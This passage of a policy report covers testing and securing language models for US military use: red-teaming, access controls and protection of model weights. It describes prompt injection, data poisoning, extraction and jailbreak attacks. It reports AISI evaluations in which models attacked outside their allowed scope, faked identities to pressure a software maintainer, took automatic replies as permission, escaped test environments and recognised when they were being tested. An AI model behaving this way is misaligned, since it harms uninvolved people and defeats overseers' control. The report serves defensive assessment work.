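The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it would assess the models' risks and opportunities during prototyping and was applying risk management practices throughout. It declined to say whether it had tested the models before the awards. Anthropic cited rigorous safety testing and certification under an international standard for managing AI. That certification covers how a company manages its AI work, so it cannot replace counting a model's errors on a military task.

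Khlaaf's conclusion is well supported for the most demanding uses. Showing that a model fails no more than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 relevant trials without a failure, or a larger test with very few failures, and neither the suppliers nor the Pentagon appears to have published such a result. Her argument is weaker as a judgment on commercial models in general, because she gave no numerical threshold in the interview and the acceptable error rate is far higher for a draft memorandum than for a target list. The successors to the models she discussed may also perform better, but the department can't rely on that until someone has tested them.

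### The cuts to the operational test office

The department has fewer people for the independent assessment that Khlaaf wants. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to judge whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the original posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026.

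Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO found that the office had lost capacity. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, although some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged or ended. The officers who assess programmes told GAO that they had been given more of them, including some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case.

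The effect on general-purpose models is less direct. The office oversees weapon programmes and would probably never have examined a drafting assistant. But it lost the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, though it gained a unit for cyber testing. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast acquisition route that bypasses some of the usual steps. The sponsor of a target-ranking model should therefore ask whether the office has reviewed it. If not, the military services have their own test teams, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

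Outsiders also see less of the office's work. By August 2026 it had removed its annual reports from public view, despite a legal duty to publish them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said adversaries could use AI to compile the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible, but the department could withhold sensitive details without removing reports that had been public for years. Critics see the decision as part of a wider reduction in oversight.

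### Low stakes and the cost of delay

Supporters of faster adoption reply that waiting also carries risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that older programmes had often delivered tools that were "obsolete upon arrival" or solved the wrong problems. He cited the 13,000 targets struck in the war with Iran and said the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to expand it. That figure shows that forces used Maven heavily, but it does not measure how many targets were wrong.

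Low-stakes uses need less testing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he was "all for" letting staff experiment, but for operational use he wanted the companies' test results combined with government tests. A drafting assistant for parking notices might need only the 29 trials in the first row of the table, since a person reads each notice and can correct it.

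Khlaaf objects that administrative work feeds into larger decisions, so small errors can accumulate until they affect an operation. For example, a wrong stock figure in a routine summary might be copied into a supply estimate and then into a plan that sends a brigade out with too little fuel. This is a reason to trace where an output will be used before calling it low-stakes, but not to test parking notices as strictly as fuel figures.

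The argument about delay depends on test results. If planners working by hand make serious errors in 3 percent of 500 summaries a week, and the summariser would reduce that to 1 percent, each week of delay causes ten avoidable errors. If the summariser would raise the rate to 5 percent, each week of delay prevents ten. Only a test comparing the two can show which case applies. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators stop trusting a model whose failures nobody has identified and work around it in the field.

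The headquarters can reduce the harm from delay by running the summariser alongside the existing process while the test continues. Planners would keep writing summaries by hand, and analysts would compare them with the model's. The commander would get evidence from current reports on the real network, and no convoy would depend on the model's answer.

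## Attacking the model before an adversary does

Mission testing measures how often a system fails in ordinary use. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the system fail, for example by writing the kind of misleading document that an enemy might plant.

### How a test runs

The sponsor first chooses an adversary and an asset, which is whatever the adversary wants to steal, corrupt or disable. For the intelligence summariser, the adversary might be a foreign intelligence service that can plant documents but cannot log in to the secret network, and the asset might be the planners' knowledge of where that country's brigades are. A separate test might cover a clerk who has an account and wants to read reports above his clearance. Testers told only to "break the model" will probably report rude or strange answers that would not matter in a war.

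The sponsor then decides what access the testers get. Testers who can only submit documents have the same access as the foreign service. Testers will find more weaknesses per day if they can also read the model's standing instructions and the search software's settings. This partly makes up for having less time, since they may have two weeks while a foreign service can work on the problem for a year. An official who reads "no successful attacks" in a report should ask how many hours the testers had and what they could see.

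During the attacks, testers record every attempt, including failures, along with the model version and settings. If a report lists 12 successes but not the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the attack works one time in ten or one in a thousand.

The testers grade each success by the harm it would cause and by how easily an adversary could repeat it. As with other test limits, the headquarters should decide beforehand which grades block deployment. It might use grades like these:

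| Grade | Example for the summariser | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A planted document removes an enemy brigade from the summary, and planners do not notice | No deployment until a retest succeeds |
| High | A clerk obtains text from a report above his clearance | No deployment with that collection connected |
| Moderate | A planted document makes the summary unreadable, and planners go back to the reports | Deployment with a deadline for the fix |
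| Low | The summary repeats a propaganda phrase | An entry in the log |

After engineers fix a weakness, the testers repeat the original attack, then try variants the engineers have not seen, since a filter that blocks one wording may let another through. They also repeat some of the ordinary performance tests, in case the fix has made the system less useful. For example, a filter that deleted every sentence containing a command would stop hidden instructions, but it would also delete the genuine orders in captured enemy documents, which are often what analysts most want to read.

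### Four classes of attack

- Poisoned training data. Someone tampers with the material from which a model learns, which can plant the kind of hidden trigger that the depot could not find with ordinary questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied such attacks with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their work suggests that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed, according to AISI (2026).
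- Prompt injection. The attacker needs no account on the system, only a way to get a document into the model's input. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as "significantly more robust" to this attack than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim rests on the company's own tests, and a more robust model can still fail.
- Extraction of data. The attacker asks questions that lead the system to reveal documents, its standing instructions or fragments of its training data. Each question may look harmless on its own.
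- Evasion of safeguards. A user words a forbidden request so that the model's refusals and filters do not stop it, which practitioners call a jailbreak.

According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the safeguards of every system the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested were still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That delay may deter someone with little motivation, but it would not deter an intelligence service. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces general bypasses against the best-defended systems.

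### Testing the model and testing the system

Attacking the model alone is cheaper than attacking the whole system, which includes search software, user permissions, tools and staff, but the results can be quite different. The same is true of ordinary performance tests.

Suppose a hidden instruction works in 10 of 100 attempts on the model alone. If the headquarters' software discards the part of the file containing the instruction, the attack never reaches the model, and the system is safer than the model test suggested. The system can also be less safe than the test suggested. The model might refuse to reveal a restricted report in all 500 attempts, while the search software keeps a copy of every report it retrieves in a folder that any clerk can open.

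The system also includes the supplier's filters, and many developers use classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Testers may switch these off to see what the model does without them, and may also test with them running to measure the protection users get. A military version may use different filters from the public product, so the official should ask which configuration the supplier tested.

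### From a finding to a limit

Engineers can respond to a finding by trying to make the model resist the attack, or by containment, which usually takes one of three forms.

Removing a tool can fix a weakness found in testing. Suppose the summariser has an email account, and a planted document gets it to send a summary to an outside address in 3 of 100 attempts. Better instructions to the model might reduce that to 1 in 100. Removing the account reduces it to zero, but takes perhaps a minute of a clerk's time for each summary.

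If planted instructions arrive mainly in captured documents, the headquarters can remove those documents from the summariser's collection and have analysts read them instead. Planners would get that information later, so the commander has to weigh the delay against the risk of leaving the documents in.

The commander can also forbid specific uses of the model. Suppose testers can push a decoy to the top of a target list in 8 of 40 attempts by planting one false report, and nobody knows how to prevent it. The commander can then forbid using the model to rank targets but still allow it to write summaries.

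The choice between lowering an attack's success rate and removing the tool it exploits depends on whether the headquarters can tolerate a single success. A lower rate may be enough if the attack inserts a misleading phrase in a routine summary, but if it sends a classified summary to an outside address, removing the model's email account is the better response. The security file should record which finding led to each limit. Otherwise a new staff officer who finds the missing account inconvenient may have it restored without knowing why it was removed.

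### Persistence and small success rates

An attack that succeeds only 2 percent of the time can still be a serious problem because an adversary can try again. As in mission testing, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate per try. With a 2 percent success rate and 50 tries, that chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
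|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 65 percent | over 99 percent | over 99 percent |
| 2 percent | 18 percent | 64 percent | 98 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 22 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent | 18 percent |

To keep the risk over 50 tries at about 5 percent, the success rate per try must be no more than about 0.1 percent. Limiting the number of tries can be easier. If the system locks an account after five suspicious requests, an attack that works 2 percent of the time has less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding from that account. Locking accounts works against the clerk, who has to log in, but does little against planted documents, because the foreign service can leave 50 of them where it expects the army to look.

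Real tries are rarely independent. A document that fails to mislead the model once may fail every time, so 50 copies may be no better than one. An adversary who can see the results will learn from the failures and do better than the table's figures. Offices that share a model also share its weaknesses, so a document that misleads the summariser in one headquarters will probably mislead it in others.

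AI also makes repeated attempts cheaper. In December 2026 AISI reported on models that attacked a hardened simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no security staff defended the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Even so, officials estimating how many attempts an adversary can afford should no longer assume that a person has to carry out each one.

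### The Pentagon's own exercises

The best-documented American defence exercise concerned military medicine. In January 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced the results of a pilot in its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the pilot, in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three well-known language models as summarisers of clinical notes and as chatbots that give medical advice. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'* reports that the participants invented patients instead of using real records, and that the organisers did not tell them which models they were testing, to prevent bias.

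The participants reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, including demographic biases. The choice of participants was sensible because a doctor can spot that a drug allergy is missing from a summary when a security specialist might not.

The published figure shows that clinicians can find many problems, but readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it because the Pentagon did not say how many attempts the participants made or how many findings it confirmed. It also did not say how serious the findings were. It declined to name the models, so a hospital commander could not use the announcement to choose among them. The participants were volunteers, who may have been more interested in AI, or more suspicious of it, than their colleagues.

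The pilot's most useful product may be its test cases. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future suppliers. With these datasets, a hospital could run the old attacks on each new model in a day and have its clinicians look for new attacks. The AI office also told DefenseScoop that it was writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. It is unclear how much of this work has been done. The official who led the pilot headed the Responsible AI Division, which was short of staff by early 2026.

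The office also offered a financial bounty in a spring 2024 exercise, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. Bounties attract skilled attackers, but they can lead people to submit many easy findings unless the payment rises with severity.

In 2025 DARPA began a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a red team for AI-enabled military systems such as autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The team is to combine attacks on the AI with physical deception, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. This is closer to war than red-teaming a chatbot, because an enemy who jams a drone's radio link may also alter what its camera sees. DARPA does not appear to have published results. Many of the systems probably use purpose-built vision models, so any results would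 apply only partly to language models.

### Executive Order 14409 and the government institutes

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency for signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

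Participation is voluntary. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Two days after the signing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the responsibility on developers, saying they must be "careful and thoughtful" about how others could weaponise their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

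The argument for a voluntary scheme is that willing developers may share more and releases are not delayed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the weaknesses: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also create a target for attackers. However, the government has other ways to apply pressure. The same report mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

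The main limitation for an approving official is that the NSA's process measures what a model could do to computer networks, not how easily a planted document could mislead the intelligence summariser. A review under the order therefore cannot replace an attack on the summariser itself. Designation as a covered model is still a good reason to be strict about the model's network access. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention the offices that buy the models. An official could ask the supplier or the NSA for the relevant parts of an assessment.

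The civilian counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to it for security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. OpenAI has since backed federal testing of advanced models and suggested that CAISI could run it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements between the government and developers did not cover every frontier company or require the results to be published.

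AISI does similar work in Britain and publishes more of it. The two institutes sometimes test together, as they did in 2026 with Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Neither approves models for military use, but an official can use their findings to choose which attacks to try on the military system.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in September 2026, tests whether a model will attack people nobody asked it to attack. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, a model has to break into a particular machine as a cybersecurity exercise, and the instructions list the networks it may attack. The model usually starts with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access appears to be on by accident. A second model simulates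 the network and the outside world, so no real system is at risk.

The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted how often the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target uses. In these scenarios, the software belonged to open-source developers outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never tried to, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. In some runs, Astra also invented identities to deceive the developers.

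The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This reduced full attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. If the remaining rate of about 8 percent held, a unit that ran ten such exercises would still have a 57 percent chance of at least one attack on an outsider.

Astra's requests for permission offered limited protection. In the same ten scenarios, without the added sentence, it asked the operator for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs. Each time it received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. An armed force that relies on an agent to ask before acting should ensure that a person answers and that the agent cannot act on silence or a standard reply.

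The 29.2 percent figure depends on the test's conditions and design. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to try to block such behaviour, and it thinks they would probably have stopped much of it. The scenarios resembled earlier incidents in which models had misbehaved, so they are not a sample of ordinary work. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, cites a rate of up to 12 percent from an earlier version of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later put Astra at 32 percent and Sol at 7 percent.

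OpenAI's own evidence seems to point the other way. Its system card, the safety document for the model, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results can be right, because most coding tasks have a permitted solution, whereas AISI's exercises left the model stuck with an apparent way out through the internet. An official approving a coding assistant should give more weight to OpenAI's result, and one approving an agent for offensive cyber exercises should give more weight to AISI's.

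Of the eight models compared in the later study, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code most often, in 60 percent of runs, while the company's newer Opus 5.5 never did. A low rate did not always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of the attack, rather than the limits of the exercise or possible harm. A more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome those obstacles.

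Järviniemi and colleagues also found that asking a model what it would do is a poor test of how it will act. They reconstructed a real incident in simulation and added evidence that the target was an uninvolved person. When questioned directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue the task. Even after they added a section to its notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An assessor should therefore give the model a task and watch what it does.

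### When the test harms outsiders

The real incident occurred at AISI in July 2026. The institute was running cyber tests with live internet access so that agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. It had also disabled the models' cyber classifiers. OpenAI notes in its account of the tests that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet.

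AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers.

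In a more serious failure the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration left a supplier's test environment connected to the internet.

A military test range therefore needs containment of its own. The test team should block outgoing connections by default, use invented documents and credentials, watch the runs live and name someone who can stop them. These precautions matter most when testers have turned off the supplier's safeguards, because the range may then be the only barrier left. Someone should also attack the range to look for flaws before the model is tested on it. In AISI's later test on the hardened network, a router error let the models reach protected services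 without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the attack easier than the designers intended.

### What a clean result leaves open

Adversarial tests can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. If the depot's model lets no hidden order through in 200 attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an adversary with 50 tries would have about a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of. An adversary may find another kind, so a system that passes still needs limits on its tools and data.

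Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. But Astra's judgement was not always sound. In the September test, it called a string of characters artificial on the grounds that it was 63 characters long, but the string had 64.

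A model that recognises a test can also look safer than it is. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from this suspicion. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated. If officials excused bad behaviour because the model knew it was being tested, they could dismiss almost any finding.

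A headquarters can make it harder for the summariser to detect a test by planting test documents among real ones. It can do this while the summariser runs alongside the manual process, when a successful attack would do no harm. The documents should come from the usual sources in the usual format, and only the test team should know which they are. The model would have fewer clues that it was being tested than in a simulation, but the testers could not rule out that it had detected one.

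## Limiting what the model can reach

Because adversarial tests can miss weaknesses, the official also needs technical limits on what the model can reach. These limits are built into the network, the search software and the other programs around the model. Each one stops some failures but not others, so most systems need several.

### Networks and impact levels

The US armed forces keep separate networks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. According to a Reuters report carried by the cybersecurity site teiss, unclassified networks typically serve administration, while classified ones handle more sensitive work such as mission planning or weapons targeting. A model that summarises intelligence on the secret network cannot email its summary to an internet address, because no ordinary connection links that network to the internet.

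The Pentagon assigns cloud services impact levels, which limit how sensitive the information a service holds may be. Level 2 is for public information. A service qualifies for it by passing FedRAMP, the federal government's general security programme for cloud services, according to the Department of Defense's tailoring guide. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information and requires additional controls specific to defence. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* reports that the Navy has made GenAI.mil its standard service for generative AI at Level 5.

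An impact level applies to the whole environment and does not determine which user may read which file. A list of soldiers' medical appointments may be properly stored at Level 5 even though very few of the platform's users have any reason to see it. The tailoring guide is also little help above Level 5, because it does not cover the differences between classification levels. It only refers officials to existing policies for sensitive compartmented information, intelligence that only people admitted to a particular compartment may read.

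### Checking each retrieval against the user's rights

Within a network, a login identifies the user, and the user's clearance and compartments determine what they may read. A model can bypass these limits if it reads documents through a service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person.

Suppose an intelligence staff stores its reports in twelve compartments, and one analyst's account can open three of them. The search software behind the summariser uses a service account that can open all twelve, because it has to serve every analyst. The other nine are therefore exposed to her even though her own account works correctly. When she asks what is known about a certain port, the software copies the ten most relevant passages into the model's input. If the relevant passages were spread evenly across the compartments, seven or eight of the ten would come from compartments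 she may not open. The model would blend them into one fluent paragraph, and she might not realise that she had read anything forbidden.

The remedy is for the search software to pass on the analyst's identity with every request and search only the three compartments she may open. No question can then extract the forbidden passages, because they never reach the model. If the software instead gives the model all ten passages and instructs it to keep nine compartments secret, the protection depends on the model following that instruction, and a cleverly worded question may get around it.

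An assessor should look for some less obvious gaps in such a system:

- The software may save summaries and reuse them to reduce costs. A summary written for a colleague with access to all twelve compartments could then reach the analyst. Each saved summary needs the labels of every report that went into it.
- The software may store a copy of users' rights and refresh it once a week. An analyst who loses access on Monday could keep reading until Sunday.
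- A list of sources may include the titles of reports the analyst cannot open, and a title alone can reveal that an operation exists.

An assessor can test for all of these by placing a harmless made-up fact in each of the nine closed compartments and asking the model about it from the analyst's account.

Some suppliers present retrieval itself as the safeguard. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, the chief executive of Unstructured, a company that prepares data for AI, says retrieval gives analysts only the data their job function allows. He has a commercial interest in this claim, and it is true only of systems that check the analyst's job function before returning data. Retrieval through an unrestricted service account does not provide this protection.

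The check also relies on correct labels. On 7 October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage its classification processes (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The memorandum behind it attributes "dysfunction" to outdated procedures. Faster labelling would help retrieval, since software cannot check a document that has no label. But if a labelling model labelled 1 percent of 100,000 documents too low, the search software, working as designed, would release 1,000 documents to people who should not see them. An official could have people check a sample of the labels before connecting newly labelled documents to the summariser.

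Strict access checks can make summaries less accurate even when they work. The best report on the port may be in a compartment closed to the analyst, and her summary will then be wrong by omission. A note that the software withheld some reports would warn her, but it would also confirm that such reports exist. In an article in The News International, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation, calls the wider problem a Catch-22, because too much data creates security threats and too little makes the tool less useful. Intelligence staffs faced this choice long before AI. A commander can handle it in the usual way, by having someone with full access review the most important summaries.

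### Why nobody can reliably filter what a model has learned

Retrieval draws on separate, labeled documents, and software can withhold one without affecting the rest. Training instead adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, by small amounts in response to each document. The trained weights contain no separate entry for a particular report and no label to check, and the same weights produce the answers for every user.

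If a developer trained one model on all twelve compartments, the staff could try to protect the nine closed ones in several ways. They could train the model to refuse certain questions, but testers regularly find ways around refusals. They could filter the answers, but a filter might catch an agent's name and still miss a harmless-looking recommendation, based on that agent's report, to avoid a certain port. Researchers have also developed methods for making a model forget material, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

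Separate models would be safer than one model trained on all compartments, but twelve compartments allow 4,095 combinations of access, too many to train a model for each. Training one model per compartment is possible, but an analyst with access to three compartments would then have to consult three models. She would lose the connections between compartments, which are a large part of the reason for training on all of them together.

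The dependable rule is to give a trained model every access restriction that applies to any of its training data. Only people with access to all twelve compartments could then use the combined model, and the analyst with three could not use it at all. Mistakes are also harder to correct in a trained model than in a search index. If someone adds a report to the wrong collection, an administrator can delete it from the index in a minute. To be confident that a trained model no longer contains the report, the administrator has to go back to a version from before the mistake and train again.

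The same problem can arise by accident if a system keeps learning from its users' questions and documents. The Department of Defense lists continued training after deployment among the threats to AI systems. An official who approves retrieval should therefore confirm that the supplier has switched off any such learning.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing an American defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data (summarised in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). At the time, language models on classified networks could read secret documents to answer questions but did not learn from them. The plan would bring a copy of a company's model and the classified data together in an accredited data centre.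 The government would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the trained models performed.

These conditions deal mainly with leaks to outsiders and to the companies. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a concern about leaks inside the department. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* reports his view that the information would be unlikely to become public, because the models would be for military use only, but that staff could receive information above their clearance if the whole department shared one model. Neither government ownership of the data nor an accredited building would prevent that. Using a separate model for each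 group with the same access would prevent it, but with the drawback described above.

Training on sensitive material could still make a model more useful. Engadget suggests that such models could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public. A model might also learn to read radar images or military shorthand that rarely appears in public text. Much of that skill does not depend on the most sensitive facts, so a developer could train the model on older or less sensitive material and leave current secrets to retrieval, where software can check each user's access rights. Before approving training on a sensitive collection, an official should ask for the trained model to be compared with an ordinary model that retrieves from the same collection. If the trained model makes 8 serious errors in 300 cases and the other makes 9, the gain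 is too small to justify giving up control over who sees individual documents.

It is unclear whether training on classified data has begun. The lack of suitable computing power that James Mazol described as the obstacle may ease. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for sensitive intelligence work. These centres could run existing models or train new ones, so the announcement does not show whether training has begun. The description of the models that recently joined GenAI.mil as "military-tuned" does not show this either, because a developer can tune a model for military use with unclassified documents.

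### Tools and outgoing connections

A model that only returns text can mislead its reader, but one with tools can also change other systems, so each tool needs its own permission. The safest starting point is a list of the tools the job requires, with all others blocked. A model that summarises reports, for example, might have a tool to search them but not edit them. If staff later want it to book meetings, they can let it propose calendar entries for a person to confirm.

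The service account problem applies to tools as well. If an agent uses its own powerful account to change supply orders, a clerk who isn't allowed to change orders can ask the agent to do it. The ordering system should check the clerk's rights and give the agent no more authority than the person it works for. For an agent that runs overnight with no user present, staff should create an account with only the rights its task needs.

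Even a permitted tool can cause harm. An agent that may create calendar entries could copy a secret sentence into an entry that the whole headquarters can read. Some capabilities are especially risky in combination. To steal data with a planted document, an outsider needs a system that reads text from strangers, has access to sensitive material and can send something out. Removing any one of these three stops that kind of theft. A summariser that must read both captured documents and secret reports should therefore have no means of sending anything out.

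Blocking outgoing connections at the network limits what the model can reach even if someone has configured a tool badly. The Department of Defense's guide includes the principle of denying connections by default and allowing named exceptions. Any exception could still let data out. For example, if the system may fetch pages from an approved website, it can put data into the address it requests, and anyone who can read that website's records will receive it. An assessor should ask what data could be sent through each exception, as well as where it would go. The guide requires a security agreement for links to other military systems, which also helps keep those systems' defenders from mistaking the AI for an intruder.

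### Logs

Without logs, nobody can tell whether the other limits worked, although logs prevent nothing directly. For each request, including those it refuses, the system should record the user, the question, the documents retrieved, the tools called, the answer and the model version. A security officer would want to know the same day if an analyst who normally asks 20 questions a day about fuel asked 400 about the names of agents and the software refused most of them.

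The full log may be the most sensitive file in the system. It contains questions from every analyst and passages from all twelve compartments, so an administrator who can read it needs access to all twelve. The staff can reduce the problem by recording document numbers instead of passages, although an investigator would then have to retrieve the documents to find out what the model received.

An attacker can also make logs less useful by flooding them. A Department of Defense guide warns of queries designed to make monitoring burdensome. Limiting the number of requests per user helps with this. The guide lets an authorising official accept the risk of not monitoring a system at all if the official documents the reason and obtains a policy exception. That may be reasonable for an experiment on a disconnected laptop but hard to defend for a system that processes intelligence.

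### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers, where none of the limits described so far apply. The thief can undo the training that makes the model refuse requests, and can search for attacks on the model, making as many attempts as the hardware allows without anyone noticing. An attack found this way will probably also work on the original. If the developer trained the model on classified reports, the thief may recover parts of them.

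Encryption protects the stored file, but the server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so security depends more on the people who administer the server. Few accounts should be able to read the file, and two people should have to approve any change to it. Limiting the rate of outgoing data also helps, because the weights are much larger than the model's answers. A one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to leave through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, which would give defenders time to spot the transfer. The limit would not hinder the planners, because two hundred summaries a day would barely use the connection. It would not stop an administrator from carrying the weights out on a disk.

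An outsider can also imitate a model without access to its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The Department of Defense lists this among the threats to deployed systems. Limits on the number of requests slow the process. When the system is retired, the staff must destroy the weights along with the data and test results. In a cloud, they do this by destroying the encryption keys, which makes the remaining copies unreadable.

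### Where the model runs

Where the model runs determines who controls it day to day. It could run in the supplier's cloud, in a government enclave (a closed environment that the government controls), or on a device in the field, such as a rugged laptop or a drone. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, but contracts and technical designs can change it.

| | Supplier's cloud | Government enclave | Device in the field |
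|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update the model | The supplier, possibly without asking | Government administrators, using files from the supplier | The unit's technicians, often only at base |
| Who can watch its use | The government, and the supplier unless the design prevents it | Government administrators | Whoever has the device; others after it reconnects |
| Who can switch it off | The supplier or the government | The government | Whoever has the device; others only over a working link |
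| Who is best placed to steal the weights | An intruder or insider at the supplier | An insider or contractor in the enclave | An enemy who captures the device |

A model in the supplier's cloud receives security fixes soonest, and the supplier's specialists may notice an attack that a small military team would miss. But the supplier can also change the tested version or end the service during an operation. A day's outage would only inconvenience an office that uses the model for drafting, but it could be much worse for a headquarters that plans strikes with one, so the commander there has good reason to prefer an enclave.

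In an enclave, the government decides when to install an update, so the version that passed the tests stays in place until then, but so do its known weaknesses. If administrators take six weeks to bring a fix onto the secret network, an adversary who reads the supplier's public notice has six weeks to exploit the weakness. The official should set a maximum delay for urgent fixes and name the people who will retest the model.

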